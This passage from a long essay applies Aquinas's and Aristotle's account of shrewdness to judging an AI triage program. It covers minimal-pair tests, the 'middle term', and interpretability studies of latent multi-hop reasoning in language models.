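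The judge should first ask experienced nurses what each version calls for, and drop any pair they disagree about. The judge then gives the program each version in a fresh session, in the form a patient's message would take, without asking what is important. The judge records what the program does and ignores its explanation. The irrelevant changes should be distracting, because a steady result is weak evidence if they are too feeble to sway any system, a problem Kilov and colleagues note with their own irrelevant details. A new weekday is easy to ignore, so in some pairs the irrelevant change should be the daughter mentioning that her cat has just died.

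In an example with invented numbers, a judge tests two systems on 40 decisive pairs and 40 irrelevant ones and counts how often each system changes its action.

| | Changes when a decisive fact changes | Changes when an irrelevant fact changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 34 of 40 (0.85) | 3 of 40 (0.075) | 0.775 |
| System B | 34 of 40 (0.85) | 20 of 40 (0.50) | 0.35 |

A judge who ran only the decisive pairs would rate the two systems equal. But System B also changes its action in half of the irrelevant pairs, where nothing important has changed, so many of its 34 changes in the decisive pairs may have had little to do with the decisive fact. Subtracting the rate of change in the irrelevant pairs from the rate in the decisive pairs allows for this.

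The subtraction also gives a score of about zero to two kinds of system that understand nothing. A program that sends an ambulance to everybody never changes its action, so it scores 0 minus 0, though it would pass a test made up only of irrelevant changes. A program that tosses a coin to choose between two actions changes its action about half the time in both kinds of pair, so the two rates roughly cancel.

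The difference can understate the proportion of cases that a system understands. Suppose System B changes its action for no good reason half the time and, independently, sometimes responds to the decisive fact. To reach 0.85 overall, it would have to respond to the fact in 70% of cases, because the remaining 0.35 is 70% of the other half. The same calculation gives System A about 84%. On that assumption, System B notices much of what matters but also often changes its action without good reason. Knowing this may help someone repair it, but the clinic would still be wrong to use it, because nobody reading its replies could tell the sound changes from the stray ones.

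With only forty pairs of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14 either way for System A and 0.19 for System B, assuming the pairs are independent. The gap between the two systems is too large to be due to chance, though a gap of 0.1 could be.

Counting changes can also mislead. A program that sent the ambulance to the bored man and offered the muddled one a new appointment would have changed its action, so the judge must also check that each action is the right one. And since a model's answers can vary from one run to the next, the judge should submit some messages twice without changing anything. If System B gave different answers to identical messages nearly half the time, its problem would be general inconsistency rather than the dead cat.

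Finally, the judge should read the six decisive pairs in which System A failed to change its action. If they are scattered, System A is fairly good but sometimes slips. If all six involve new medicines, it has a blind spot, and the clinic shouldn't let it handle messages about them, however high its total.

### Is it only the wording?

One objection to this test is that every minimal pair changes some words, so a program could pass by responding to the words alone. It might have learned that "muddled" goes with ambulances and "bored" doesn't, as the crude program in the clinic had learned about "fell". The program would then look as if it saw the danger to the father when it had only learned a shortcut. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) warns more broadly that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. It calls this the "facsimile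 problem" and credits it to Haas and colleagues.

The objection is right about any single pair, but the judge can answer it by varying the words and the fact separately. To test the same fact without any word for confusion, the judge can have the daughter write that her father called her by her mother's name this morning and couldn't work the kettle. The right action is still to call an ambulance. The judge can then keep the alarming word but change the fact, by having the daughter write "*I'm* a bit muddled today", where "muddled" no longer describes her father.

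A program that follows the fact through a dozen such changes could still be relying on a very long list of phrases, but each new paraphrase would require a longer list, which makes that explanation less believable. The cases also need to be new, because old ones may have been in the program's training data. Rojas reports that Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason. A clinic can write its own cases, and some should involve unfamiliar problems, such as a toddler and a missing button battery, to test whether the program also succeeds beyond falls and blood thinners.

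Paraphrases and new cases can show that the decision depends on the fact, but not that the program treats the fact as a threat to the father's life. It may have learned only that confusion after a fall calls for an ambulance, whoever is confused and whenever it happened. To test this, the judge can keep the blood thinner, the fall and the confusion in the message but remove the danger. Suppose the daughter explains that all this happened last March, that her father recovered fully, and that she is filling in his medical history before Thursday. A program that still sends an ambulance was reacting to the symptoms and not to the danger. If it thanks her for the history and moves the appointment, but sends help when the fall was on Sunday, the judge has much better evidence that it sees what matters.

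## What shrewdness requires

A nurse who sees that the father's life is in danger still doesn't know what is wrong with him. The daughter has mentioned a new drug, a fall and some confusion, and the nurse has to hit on an idea that connects them. Aquinas uses "shrewdness" for the disposition to do this. He discusses it in question 49, article 4, right after his article on docility, or readiness to learn from others.

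### Finding out for oneself

Aquinas starts from the claim that a prudent person has a right estimate of what to do. In both theoretical and practical matters, people either learn right estimates from others or discover them on their own, and shrewdness makes a person well disposed to discover them.

This opening account doesn't mention speed, but Aquinas then quotes two older definitions that do, one from Aristotle and one from a writer called Andronicus. Someone who reached a right estimate slowly and alone would fit the opening account but neither of the quotations. A judge who only times a program's answers therefore ignores what Aquinas puts first.

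"By oneself" must allow for using what one has learned from others. The nurse learned from a textbook or a colleague that blood thinners make bleeding worse, but nobody told her that this might be happening to this man. Aquinas doesn't spell out this distinction, but his examples need it because they show people applying common knowledge to something they have just noticed. If the daughter had written "could it be a bleed on the brain?", the nurse's estimate would be just as right, but she would have got the link from the daughter instead of discovering it herself.

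### The middle term

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle defines quick wit as the ability to hit on the middle term instantly, in "an imperceptible moment of time" (Bouchier's translation).

The middle term links the two ends of an inference, as "light meat" links the chicken with health. In Aristotle's main example of quick wit, a man sees that the moon's bright side always faces the sun and quickly grasps the reason, which is that the moon gets its light from the sun. Aristotle sets this out with letters:

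- A is "having its bright side towards the sun".
- B is "getting its light from the sun".
- C is the moon.

Whatever gets its light from the sun has its bright side towards the sun. The moon gets its light from the sun, so its bright side is towards the sun.

The man already knew this conclusion, because he could see it in the sky. He knew that A and C go together but was missing B, the reason they do. Quick wit therefore works in the opposite direction from ordinary inference, going from a known fact back to something that would explain it. Philosophers now often call this abduction.

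Aristotle treats the middle term here as a cause, so a term that only makes the syllogism valid is not enough. For example, one could argue that the brightest thing in the night sky has its bright side towards the sun, that the moon is the brightest thing in the night sky, and that the moon therefore has its bright side towards the sun. Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but being the brightest thing in the night sky does not explain why the moon's bright side faces the sun.

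Later in the same work, Aristotle argues that every inquiry is a search for a middle term, and that the search ends once the middle term is visible. If we stood on the moon during a lunar eclipse, we would see the earth blocking the sunlight and have nothing left to ask. Shrewdness is useful to people who can't see the cause directly. The nurse has to guess because she can't look inside the father's skull, as the hospital can with a scan.

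The nurse guesses that the father has a bleed, which would explain his confusion as the sun's light explains the look of the moon. The bleed is also the middle term of the practical syllogism from which she concludes that he should go to hospital. Unlike the man looking at the moon, she learns what to do as well as why something is so.

Aquinas defends this practical use against an objection. The objector argues that shrewdness finds middle terms for demonstrations, whereas prudence doesn't demonstrate anything, because it deals with matters that could be otherwise. Aquinas answers with another of Aristotle's examples, in which someone sees that two men have become friends and guesses that they share an enemy. In the English translation, Aquinas says that shrewdness also finds the middle term in "practical syllogisms". His Latin has only *in operativis*, "in matters of action", which suits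 the example better, because the observer's conclusion is a fact about the two men, not a decision. The fact becomes practical when a decision depends on it. For instance, someone who wants to meet the third man would do well to guess that the two friends are his enemies before asking either of them for an introduction.

### Why the guess can be wrong

The guess about the friends is less secure than it looks when written as a syllogism. People who share an enemy become friends; these two share an enemy; so they have become friends. The observer has seen only the conclusion, and the shared enemy doesn't follow from it. The two men may have settled an old debt, seen their children marry, or found that they like each other, and all of these would have looked the same from across the street.

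Aristotle's remaining example shows how much a guess can depend on one detail. In Aristotle's version, someone sees a man talking with a rich man and guesses that he is borrowing money. In Aquinas's commentary on the chapter, a poor man is *arguing* with a rich man, and the observer concludes that the poor man wants back something the rich man took from him. Each guess seems natural until one thinks of the other. The change in the example may come from the Latin translation Aquinas used.

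The guess about the moon is much better supported than the guess about the friends, because the bright side faces the sun throughout the month and any rival explanation would have to account for that whole pattern. The observer of the friends has only one fact to go on. To improve the guess, the observer would need to look for something they would expect from a shared enemy but not from a marriage, such as both men crossing the road to avoid the same person.

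Aquinas's wording allows for this uncertainty. He speaks of acquiring a right "estimate or opinion". In his commentary on the *Posterior Analytics*, he explains that holding an opinion means accepting something as true while allowing that it could be otherwise. A shrewd person can therefore be right without being certain. Aquinas still requires the estimate to be right, but he doesn't say how many wrong guesses a shrewd person may make.

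This requirement is harder to apply in the father's case, because an infection, a stroke, dehydration or low blood sugar could also explain why he is muddled, and the scan may show no bleed. It would be odd to conclude from a clear scan that the nurse had not been shrewd. Her premise was that he *may* be bleeding, which was correct on the evidence she had, whatever the scan shows. In practical matters, a guess can be accurate if it identifies a possibility serious enough to act on. Neither Aristotle nor Aquinas makes this point, but it follows from the form of the nurse's syllogism. A judge who marked every clear scan as a wrong guess would end up preferring programs that wait too long.

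### Good conjecture and shrewdness in the strict sense

Aquinas says that shrewdness in the strict sense is only the kind of good conjecture (*eustochia*) that finds a middle term easily and rapidly. A receptionist who can usually tell a caller's age from their voice guesses well, but doesn't explain anything by guessing. The nurse who thinks of the bleed is shrewd in the strict sense.

Aquinas then sets this distinction aside. He says that in this article "shrewdness" means good conjecture in general, because Andronicus, the philosopher who made it a part of prudence, used the word that way. Medieval readers knew a short Greek treatise on the passions and virtues under the name Andronicus. The English *Summa* translates the definition Aquinas takes from him as "a habit whereby congruities are discovered rapidly." The Latin is plainer and defines shrewdness as a habit that arises suddenly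 and finds what is fitting, with no mention of a middle term.

Andronicus's list of virtues also supports the broad reading. Aquinas reproduces it in question 48 (*The parts of prudence* on New Advent) as ten things connected with prudence. They include good counsel, shrewdness, foresight, military prudence and even physics, but good conjecture has no entry of its own. If Andronicus meant to include good conjecture at all, it fits most naturally under "shrewdness".

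Aquinas rests his choice of the broad sense on authority, but there are better reasons for it. A person in a hurry sometimes needs an action rather than an explanation. Someone who sees a toddler step off the kerb and grabs the child's coat has found what is fitting without working out why the toddler did it. The broad sense also complements docility better. People learn more than middle terms from others, so if shrewdness covered only the finding of middle terms, many of the right estimates that people discover by themselves would belong to neither part.

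A machine can more easily satisfy the broad sense by accident, which is a disadvantage for a judge. The crude program that reacts to the word "fell" quickly found the fitting thing to do for the father, and a judge needs other messages to see that it has no habit of doing so. In the strict sense, the father's case alone shows that the program failed, because it never found the bleed.

Another objection is that guessing belongs more to rhetoric, the art of persuasion, than to prudence. Aquinas replies that it can belong to both, since rhetoric also reasons about what to do, and that by guessing he means any case in which a person guesses the truth. In question 48 he describes rhetoric as using conjectures to arouse a suspicion or to persuade. A speaker's conjecture succeeds if the audience believes it, but a shrewd conjecture also has to be correct. A judge reading a program's fluent account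 of how the facts fit together therefore has to check that it is correct as well as persuasive.

### Quick guesses and slow counsel

Aristotle seems to exclude guessing from good deliberation. In *Of deliberation*, chapter 9 of book six of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that good deliberation isn't science, because nobody inquires into what they already know. It isn't opinion, because someone with an opinion has already settled on an assertion, while someone deliberating is still looking for one. It also isn't "happy guessing", because people guess in a moment and without calculating, but they take time to deliberate. He cites a common saying that one should deliberate slowly and then act swiftly. He adds that quick wit isn't good deliberation either, because it is a kind of happy guessing.

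Aquinas turns this argument into an objection to his own view. Prudence requires good counsel, and counsel should be slow. Shrewdness is fast and unreasoning, so it seems to have no place in prudence. In reply, he accepts Aristotle's proof that good counsel differs from good conjecture. We praise a guesser for seeing quickly what to do, but a person may take a long time over good counsel. He adds that a good guess can still be useful in taking counsel, and is sometimes necessary, as when something has to be done without warning.

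The reply works, since a house needs both a roof and walls, though they are different parts. But it explains only why people need shrewdness in emergencies, and Aquinas thinks shrewdness also helps with counsel in general. He doesn't say how, but plausibly it supplies possibilities for deliberation to examine. A doctor with a whole afternoon to consider the father's case can't weigh a bleed against an infection if a bleed never occurs to her, and spending longer on the other possibilities won't help.

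It is also strange for something "unreasoning" to be part of right reason. In the translation just quoted, guessers don't calculate, but *The Intellectual Virtues*, another translation of the same book, has the stronger claim that guesswork "involves no reasoning". In the moon example, the man grasps the cause at once, yet Aristotle can set out his discovery as a complete syllogism. This suggests that a shrewd person can reach a conclusion without going through any steps, even though there are good reasons for it that someone can write down afterwards, whereas a merely lucky guess may have no such reasons behind it.

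Aristotle also says that a person can reach the right conclusion about what to do through the wrong middle term, and that this is not good deliberation. Suppose the clinic's program decides that the father is having an allergic reaction to his new tablets and tells the daughter to call an ambulance. The advice is right, but the daughter will now tell the crew about an allergy and may not mention the fall. Aristotle states the requirement of a correct middle term for deliberation, not for guessing, but it should apply at least as much to shrewdness in the strict sense, which consists entirely in finding the middle term.

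In the same chapter Aristotle admits that one person may reach the right conclusion slowly and another quickly, and he requires only that good deliberation reach it at the right time. So speed alone doesn't distinguish guessing from deliberation. The difference is that deliberation involves calculation and guessing doesn't. Calculating usually takes people a while, but a reasoning model may write out a page of steps before a nurse has finished reading the message, so it can calculate as quickly as a good guesser guesses.

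Aquinas also connects shrewdness with acting quickly. In *Summa Th. II-II*, question 47, he borrows Isidore of Seville's etymology of "solicitous" as shrewd (*solers*) and alert (*citus*), and so ready to do whatever has to be done. In the article on shrewdness, he cites the same etymology as his authority for making shrewdness a part of prudence. This is a weak argument, because the supposed origin of a word can't settle what a virtue needs. But the etymology fits the saying about slow deliberation and swift action, since a prudent person may guess quickly, deliberate for as long as the case allows, and then act quickly.

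### How Aquinas changed his view

In his commentary on the *Sentences* of Peter Lombard, written when he was a young teacher in the 1250s, Aquinas treats shrewdness and good conjecture as potential parts of prudence, meaning lesser virtues connected with it (book 3, distinction 33, question 3). He later made shrewdness an integral part of prudence.

He also divides them differently there. A shrewd person finds the middle term very quickly in any subject, practical or theoretical, whether the matter is necessary or could be otherwise. Someone good at conjecture finds it reliably, but only in matters that could be otherwise. On this earlier view, a mathematician who instantly finds the middle term of a proof is shrewd but isn't making a good conjecture. In the *Summa*, good conjecture covers every subject, so the mathematician would be making one too.

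The most likely explanation is that Aquinas had read the *Ethics* more closely by then and had come to rely on Andronicus. The *Ethics* describes quick wit as a kind of happy guessing, which doesn't fit the earlier division well, and the *Summa* takes its broad definition from Andronicus.

The change matters for judging a machine because, on the later view, a program without shrewdness would lack something that prudence itself needs, rather than a talent that often accompanies it.

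But the later view also has a difficulty. If an integral part is something a virtue needs for its complete act, every prudent decision should involve shrewdness. Yet Aquinas says that a guess is *sometimes* necessary, and that people can take good counsel slowly. A prudent person might also get the right estimate from someone else. One solution is to apply the requirement to the person rather than to each decision. Someone who decides well when there is plenty of time, and badly whenever there isn't, has incomplete prudence, even though many of their decisions lack nothing. Aquinas doesn't say this in the article, but it makes sense of both remarks. On this reading, a judge should ask what a program does when it has no time to reason at length, and shouldn't mark it down for reasoning at length about a difficult message when it does have time.

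### Clear sight in the unexpected

Josef Pieper, a twentieth-century German philosopher and follower of Aquinas, builds his account of shrewdness around such sudden cases. In *The Four Cardinal Virtues*, he describes how, when something unexpected happens, one person shuts their eyes by reflex and then acts at random, perhaps with great energy, while another keeps their eyes open and quickly decides for the good. Pieper calls the second person's ability by its Latin name, *solertia*, and describes it as objectivity in unexpected situations. He thinks a person without it is liable to fall into injustice, cowardice or intemperance.

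Pieper's account goes further than Aquinas's article, which mentions the need to act without warning but doesn't discuss fear or any other passion that might distort the guess. Pieper says little about finding a middle term, but his account fits Andronicus's definition, in which the shrewd person suddenly finds what is fitting. It also explains how a quick, knowledgeable guesser might still do badly in an emergency, by being too frightened to look at what is in front of them.

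It is less clear how this applies to the clinic's program, which cannot shut its eyes and shows no obvious sign of fright. For the program, the nearest equivalent to an unexpected event is probably a message unlike those in its training data. If it responds to such a message with its most common reply, it has done roughly what Pieper warns against, whatever the cause. A judge can find out whether it does this only by testing it with some unfamiliar messages.

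### Conditions for a judge

These texts give a judge five conditions to use. Aquinas or his sources state the core of each, but the judge has to work out much of the detail.

| Condition | Explicit in the texts | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Aristotle and Andronicus both include it in their definitions | The guess must be quick enough for the occasion; no fixed time applies |
| Accuracy | Aquinas requires a right estimate | A serious possibility can count as right; shrewdness allows some misses |
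| A real link between the facts | Aristotle requires the middle term, meaning the cause; Aquinas's broad sense does not | A judge should look for the link even when the action is right |
| A stable disposition | Aquinas and Andronicus both describe a settled disposition | It takes many varied cases to show one |
| The agent's own discovery | Aquinas says "by oneself" | General knowledge may come from others, but the answer to this case may not |

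The texts differ most on the requirement of a real link. A judge who follows Aquinas's broad sense can accept a quick, correct action with no explanation behind it, as with the toddler's coat. The strict sense is the better standard for the clinic's messages, because the right action usually depends on what is wrong with the patient.

A trained program can still have a stable disposition. In his commentary on the *Posterior Analytics*, Aquinas says that people have quick wit either as a natural gift or through training. To have such a disposition, the program must reliably find such links, and one good guess about one father is hardly any evidence that it does.

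The hardest condition to check is whether the discovery is the program's own. If the program's training data included the daughter's message with a nurse's answer, the program is like a student who has seen the exam paper. It is more like the nurse if the data included only textbooks on blood thinners and head injuries, since the nurse also learned about them from others. Most real cases will fall in between, with training data that contains hundreds of similar messages and answers. Neither Aristotle nor Aquinas says how similar an earlier case can be before the discovery is no longer one's own.

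## How to test whether a network finds the middle term

Clinic messages are hard to start with when testing whether a program finds links for itself, because nobody can say how many similar messages its training data contained. Researchers have mostly used much simpler questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering takes two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it connects them, so it serves as Aristotle's middle term.

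A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can answer by muttering "that's Texas, so Austin". A network that has to answer in a single pass can't write "Texas" first. Either it represents Texas internally and uses that to reach "Austin", or it goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin" because the two names often occur together in its training data. The first route is a close counterpart of quick wit. The second only associates the end terms, but it produces the same answer just as fast.

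Such questions cover some of the other conditions for shrewdness. Answering in a single pass guarantees speed, the judge can check the answers against an atlas, and a few hundred questions can reveal a stable disposition. The judge still has to find out whether the network uses a real link and whether it found that link by itself.

### Looking for the link inside the network

Researchers can partly work out which ideas the numbers passing between a network's layers represent. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tried this on LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder links the song to the mother.

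For the first step, the researchers measured the strength of the signal for the name "Stevie" in the model's internal numbers at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and compared this with phrases that described someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". The signal was stronger for the right phrase in about 70% of cases. For the second step, they strengthened this signal inside the model and checked whether its answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. It did in about 60% of cases.

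Both steps worked together in about 40% of cases. This is modest evidence, because any change in the right direction counted as a success, so chance alone would give 50% on each step and 25% on both. Results also varied widely by subject. For up to 23% of the 52 types of question, there was evidence of both steps in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better than smaller ones at the first step but not at the second.

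Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where in the network each step happens. They tested six models on a set of 82,020 questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" They copied the numbers from one point in the network into a separate prompt that made the model describe what they represented. John Lennon, the link, tended to appear in earlier layers, at the word "Imagine", and Yoko Ono, the answer, in later layers, at the end of the question. In a version of LLaMA 2 with 40 layers, the link first appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17.

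Biran and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately, and they found the link in 41% to 78% of them, depending on the model. A network can therefore identify Lennon and still fail to reach Ono. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise reports, in its review of earlier work, that later layers often don't use a link that the network has correctly retrieved. This is a fairly exact parallel to Aristotle's requirement that the premises of a practical syllogism be both known and used. A judge who found "bleed" inside the clinic's program would not yet know whether its advice depended on it.

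Biran and colleagues suspected that these networks found the link too late. If the facts about Lennon's marriage are in the early layers, and the network only identifies Lennon after those layers, it can no longer look them up. To test this, they took the numbers from a later layer, fed them into an earlier one and let the network continue from there. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures. These figures are generous, because they tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair gave the right answer. Still, the results suggest that the networks could often have produced the right answer.

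The steps don't always follow the order of the layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) probed two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3, with questions of two, three and four steps. On the four-step questions, the final answer tended to become readable at the end of the question in an earlier layer than the links that should have led to it. Finding Texas before Austin is therefore only weak evidence that the network used Texas to reach Austin. Stronger evidence comes from changing the link and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

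### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with the question about Dallas. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, out of 30 million "features", components that each become active for a fairly recognizable idea, such as Texas or state capitals. In the copy, the features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

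The copy could be misleading, so the researchers then tested the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had identified by asking the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

The prompt still contained "Dallas", and no association between Dallas and Austin could have produced the capital of California, so the answer must have depended on whatever stood for the state. This shows very directly that a network can use a middle term without writing it down.

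Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin in the same model, working alongside the route through Texas. So an answer may come from both quick wit and association. In a familiar case both may lead to the same answer, and a judge can tell them apart only when they would lead to different ones.

The Dallas experiment shows that the model can use a link, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose to present successful cases, which they call existence proofs.

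*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a newer, broader method from Anthropic for reading, layer by layer, which words a model is disposed to produce later, including words it never writes. The researchers can also swap one such word for another, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped the states. When they suppressed this whole set of unspoken words, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In its basic form, the method covers only ideas that correspond to a single word or word-piece in the model's vocabulary, such as "Texas" but not "a slow bleed inside the skull."

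### Whose discovery is it?

Replacing the link can show that a network uses it, but not that the network found it, because people had already connected the facts about Dallas, Texas and Austin on many web pages before training.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first released as *The Two-Hop Curse*), got around this by inventing the facts. They further trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models also saw worked two-step questions about 450 of the couples, to learn the task. They then had to say where Russ's spouse was born, and do the same for 242 other couples whose facts they had learned only one at a time.

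The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Further experiments found exceptions to this apparent inability. Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer at once if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, it learned that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator, a real person it might already have learned about. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it combined them correctly in about 20% of cases. If it could combine two facts only when it could recall both, it succeeded in roughly three in ten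 of the cases where it could recall both.

These results bear on Aquinas's requirement that a shrewd person find the answer by themselves. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts in the same document are usually ones people have already recognized as related. A network that can combine only those facts has something closer to docility, because someone else has already connected them. The experiment with Nadia is better evidence of discovery, because nobody had written about her and the creator of Scala together.

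The clinic's case is more like the Dallas example than the Nadia one, because medical writing about blood thinners contains many warnings about falls and head injuries. If the program suggests a bleed, it may have learned that connection in training rather than inferred it.

### How many steps current models manage

Newer models do far better than those in these experiments. One set of questions is designed to link facts that have little to do with each other, such as the age at which Nikola Tesla died and the element with that atomic number. GPT-4 immediately answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. No model in that comparison did much better than chance on four-step questions.

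Gemini 3 Pro's prompts ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer but give the network more places to calculate before it replies. Without them it got 46% and 18%. The model also has no setting that turns written reasoning off, so there is a small chance it did some reasoning the testers couldn't see.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone further. In one series of questions, a model must identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The versions differ only in how they identify the city, and each adds a step to the one before. The table shows the share of correct answers over 20 or 50 attempts per version when the models had to reply at once.

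| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions in this trial. As a rough estimate, Astra can manage four or five steps at once, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol can manage two or three. The trial was small and informal, and repeating one question fifty times gives little evidence about other questions, but the gap between the models is very large.

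Astra's design may explain some of the gain. Astra sends its internal numbers through some layers more than once in a single pass, which gives it another chance to look up a fact in layers it has already used. Biran and colleagues did much the same by hand when they fed numbers from later layers back into earlier ones. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model, so the cause is still uncertain.

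Quick wit, as Aristotle describes it, requires finding only one middle term, and the best current models can do that without writing anything. The judge still has to test the system the clinic will actually use, because it may well be a small, cheap network closer to the models of 2024, and even the best models miss some links.

### A test by subtraction

Most judges can't look inside a network or replace its links. They can still learn a good deal by asking the same question in several forms, with written reasoning switched off and a fresh session each time. In the example, the judge asks:

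- the full question ("What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?")
- each single step ("Which state contains Dallas?" and "What is the capital of Texas?")
- the full question without its first clue ("What is the capital of the state?")

As an invented example, suppose the judge does this with 200 two-step questions. The network gets both single steps right for 160 of them, and it answers 96 of those 160 correctly in their full form. It also answers 16 of the 160 correctly when the first clue is removed, including 14 of the 96.

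| | Questions | Full form answered correctly | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both single steps right | 160 | 96 | 60% |
| Answerable without the first clue | 16 | 14 | |
| Left after subtracting these | 144 | 82 | 57% |

Dropping the first 40 questions rules out missing knowledge as the reason for a failure. If the network can't name the state Dallas is in, the judge can't tell from its failure to name the capital whether it can connect facts. Dropping these questions also removes some suspicious successes, because a network that answers "Austin" but can't name Dallas's state probably didn't use Texas as the middle term.

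Removing the 16 questions excludes answers that never depended on the first clue, since the network may output "Austin" for almost any question about a state capital. The judge subtracts 14 from the successes but all 16 from the total. The total should exclude even the two questions that the network got wrong in their full form, because a right answer to them wouldn't have counted as a success. Subtracting the 14 successes but leaving the total at 160 would give 51%, which is too low because it counts unsuitable questions as failures.

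The correction is small in this example, but such shortcuts are common enough to be worth checking for. When Biran and colleagues removed one clue or another from their questions, they had to discard roughly 10% to 14% of the full set, depending on the model.

The result of 57% is still likely to be too high. Taking "Dallas" out of the question can't expose an association between Dallas and Austin, because it removes one end of that association. Biran and colleagues therefore also took out the connecting words. They asked for the spouse of "Imagine" rather than the spouse of its performer, and discarded the question if the model still said "Yoko Ono". The judge can ask for "the capital of Dallas" in the same way. This check will throw out some genuine links, because a helpful person might also answer "Austin", assuming the questioner had made a slip. That loss is reasonable, since the remaining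 successes will be more convincing.

Neither check detects a network that has memorized the complete answer, perhaps from a quiz site that includes the same question. The best protection is to use facts that nobody has put together before, as in the case of Nadia and Scala. Making one fact new and leaving the other familiar is safer, because the experiments with fictional couples suggest that a network may fail to connect two newly taught facts even if it can connect others. The questions should also have many possible answers, so that lucky guesses are rare. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a good system from a poor one but not to rank two similar ones.

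The difference between a link and a memorized answer matters in practice because, as Yang and colleagues note, if a network stores complex facts whole, correcting a simple fact won't correct the answers that ought to depend on it. Suppose a regulator warns that a common tablet thins the blood. If a clinic's program uses that fact to reach its answers, updating the fact should change the advice for every patient who takes the tablet and has had a fall. If the program has only memorized pairs of messages and replies, someone has to find and correct each affected reply.

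### From stored facts to an unstated cause

The Dallas question provides much more help than the daughter's message does. It makes clear that there is a state to find, only one state fits, and the reader can work forwards from one fact to the next. Someone reading the daughter's message has to notice that something needs explaining and then work backwards to one of several possible causes. A network could score 100% on two-step trivia without ever making this kind of conjecture.

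Lindsey and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes much closer. They described a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the one other symptom it would be most useful to ask about. Its most likely answer was disturbed vision.

Asking about vision makes sense if the woman has pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the description didn't mention. Inside the model, the features for pregnancy and high blood pressure contributed most to a group of features for pre-eclampsia, which promoted the question about vision. Features for a rival explanation, gallbladder and bile duct disease, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to loss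 of appetite, a sign of the rival disease.

This is the best available evidence that a network can find a middle term in Aristotle's full sense. The link was a cause, nobody had stated it, and it affected what the model proposed to do next. Without this link, the model's answer followed the other candidate cause, as one would expect if it had been weighing two explanations.

But it was one textbook case with an obvious leading diagnosis, and asking for a further symptom already implies that there is something to diagnose. The other examples were less clear. For a woman who had a sudden severe headache at the gym, the model proposed asking about a stiff neck. Features for bleeding around the brain promoted that answer, which is encouraging given the father's case, but features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not particularly likely. For a man with breathlessness and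 swollen ankles, the model proposed asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had compared the possible causes. They conclude that the model often follows logical steps but also relies on many rules of thumb at once, some medically sounder than others.

A judge can borrow the form of this experiment without opening the network. The judge asks the clinic's program for the single most useful question to put to the daughter, rather than for advice on what she should do, and allows no written reasoning first. If the program answers "Did he hit his head?", that suggests it has inferred a possible bleed. The judge then makes a minimal pair by changing the blood thinner to insulin. Low blood sugar is now a strong candidate for the cause, so the program's question should change to one that checks for it.

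The program's follow-up question is more informative than the action it recommends, because the question is more likely to show which cause the program has inferred. An elderly man who is confused after a fall needs urgent help whether or not he takes a blood thinner, so a program that still recommends an ambulance after the blood thinner is removed from the description isn't necessarily taking a shortcut. The "Dallas" example is different because nobody can know which capital to name once that clue is removed.

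The program might still be relying on learned word pairs, such as "insulin" with "blood sugar" or the names of common blood thinners with "head". To make this less likely, the judge can invent a tablet called Quarlidan, state in the clinic's reference notes that it thins the blood, and have the daughter mention only the name. No text in the training data connects Quarlidan with head injuries, so the program has to make that connection itself.

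## When a fast guess can be trusted

A program that works out for itself why a fall is dangerous for someone on Quarlidan has met one of Aquinas's conditions for shrewdness, but its guesses also have to be right. The clinic can't check every guess before acting on it, so anyone judging the program needs to know in advance which kinds to trust. Psychologists have faced the same problem with the hunches of nurses, firefighters and chess players. Because a bad guess can be as convincing as a good one, their best answer is to look at how the guesser learned.

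### Intuition as recognition

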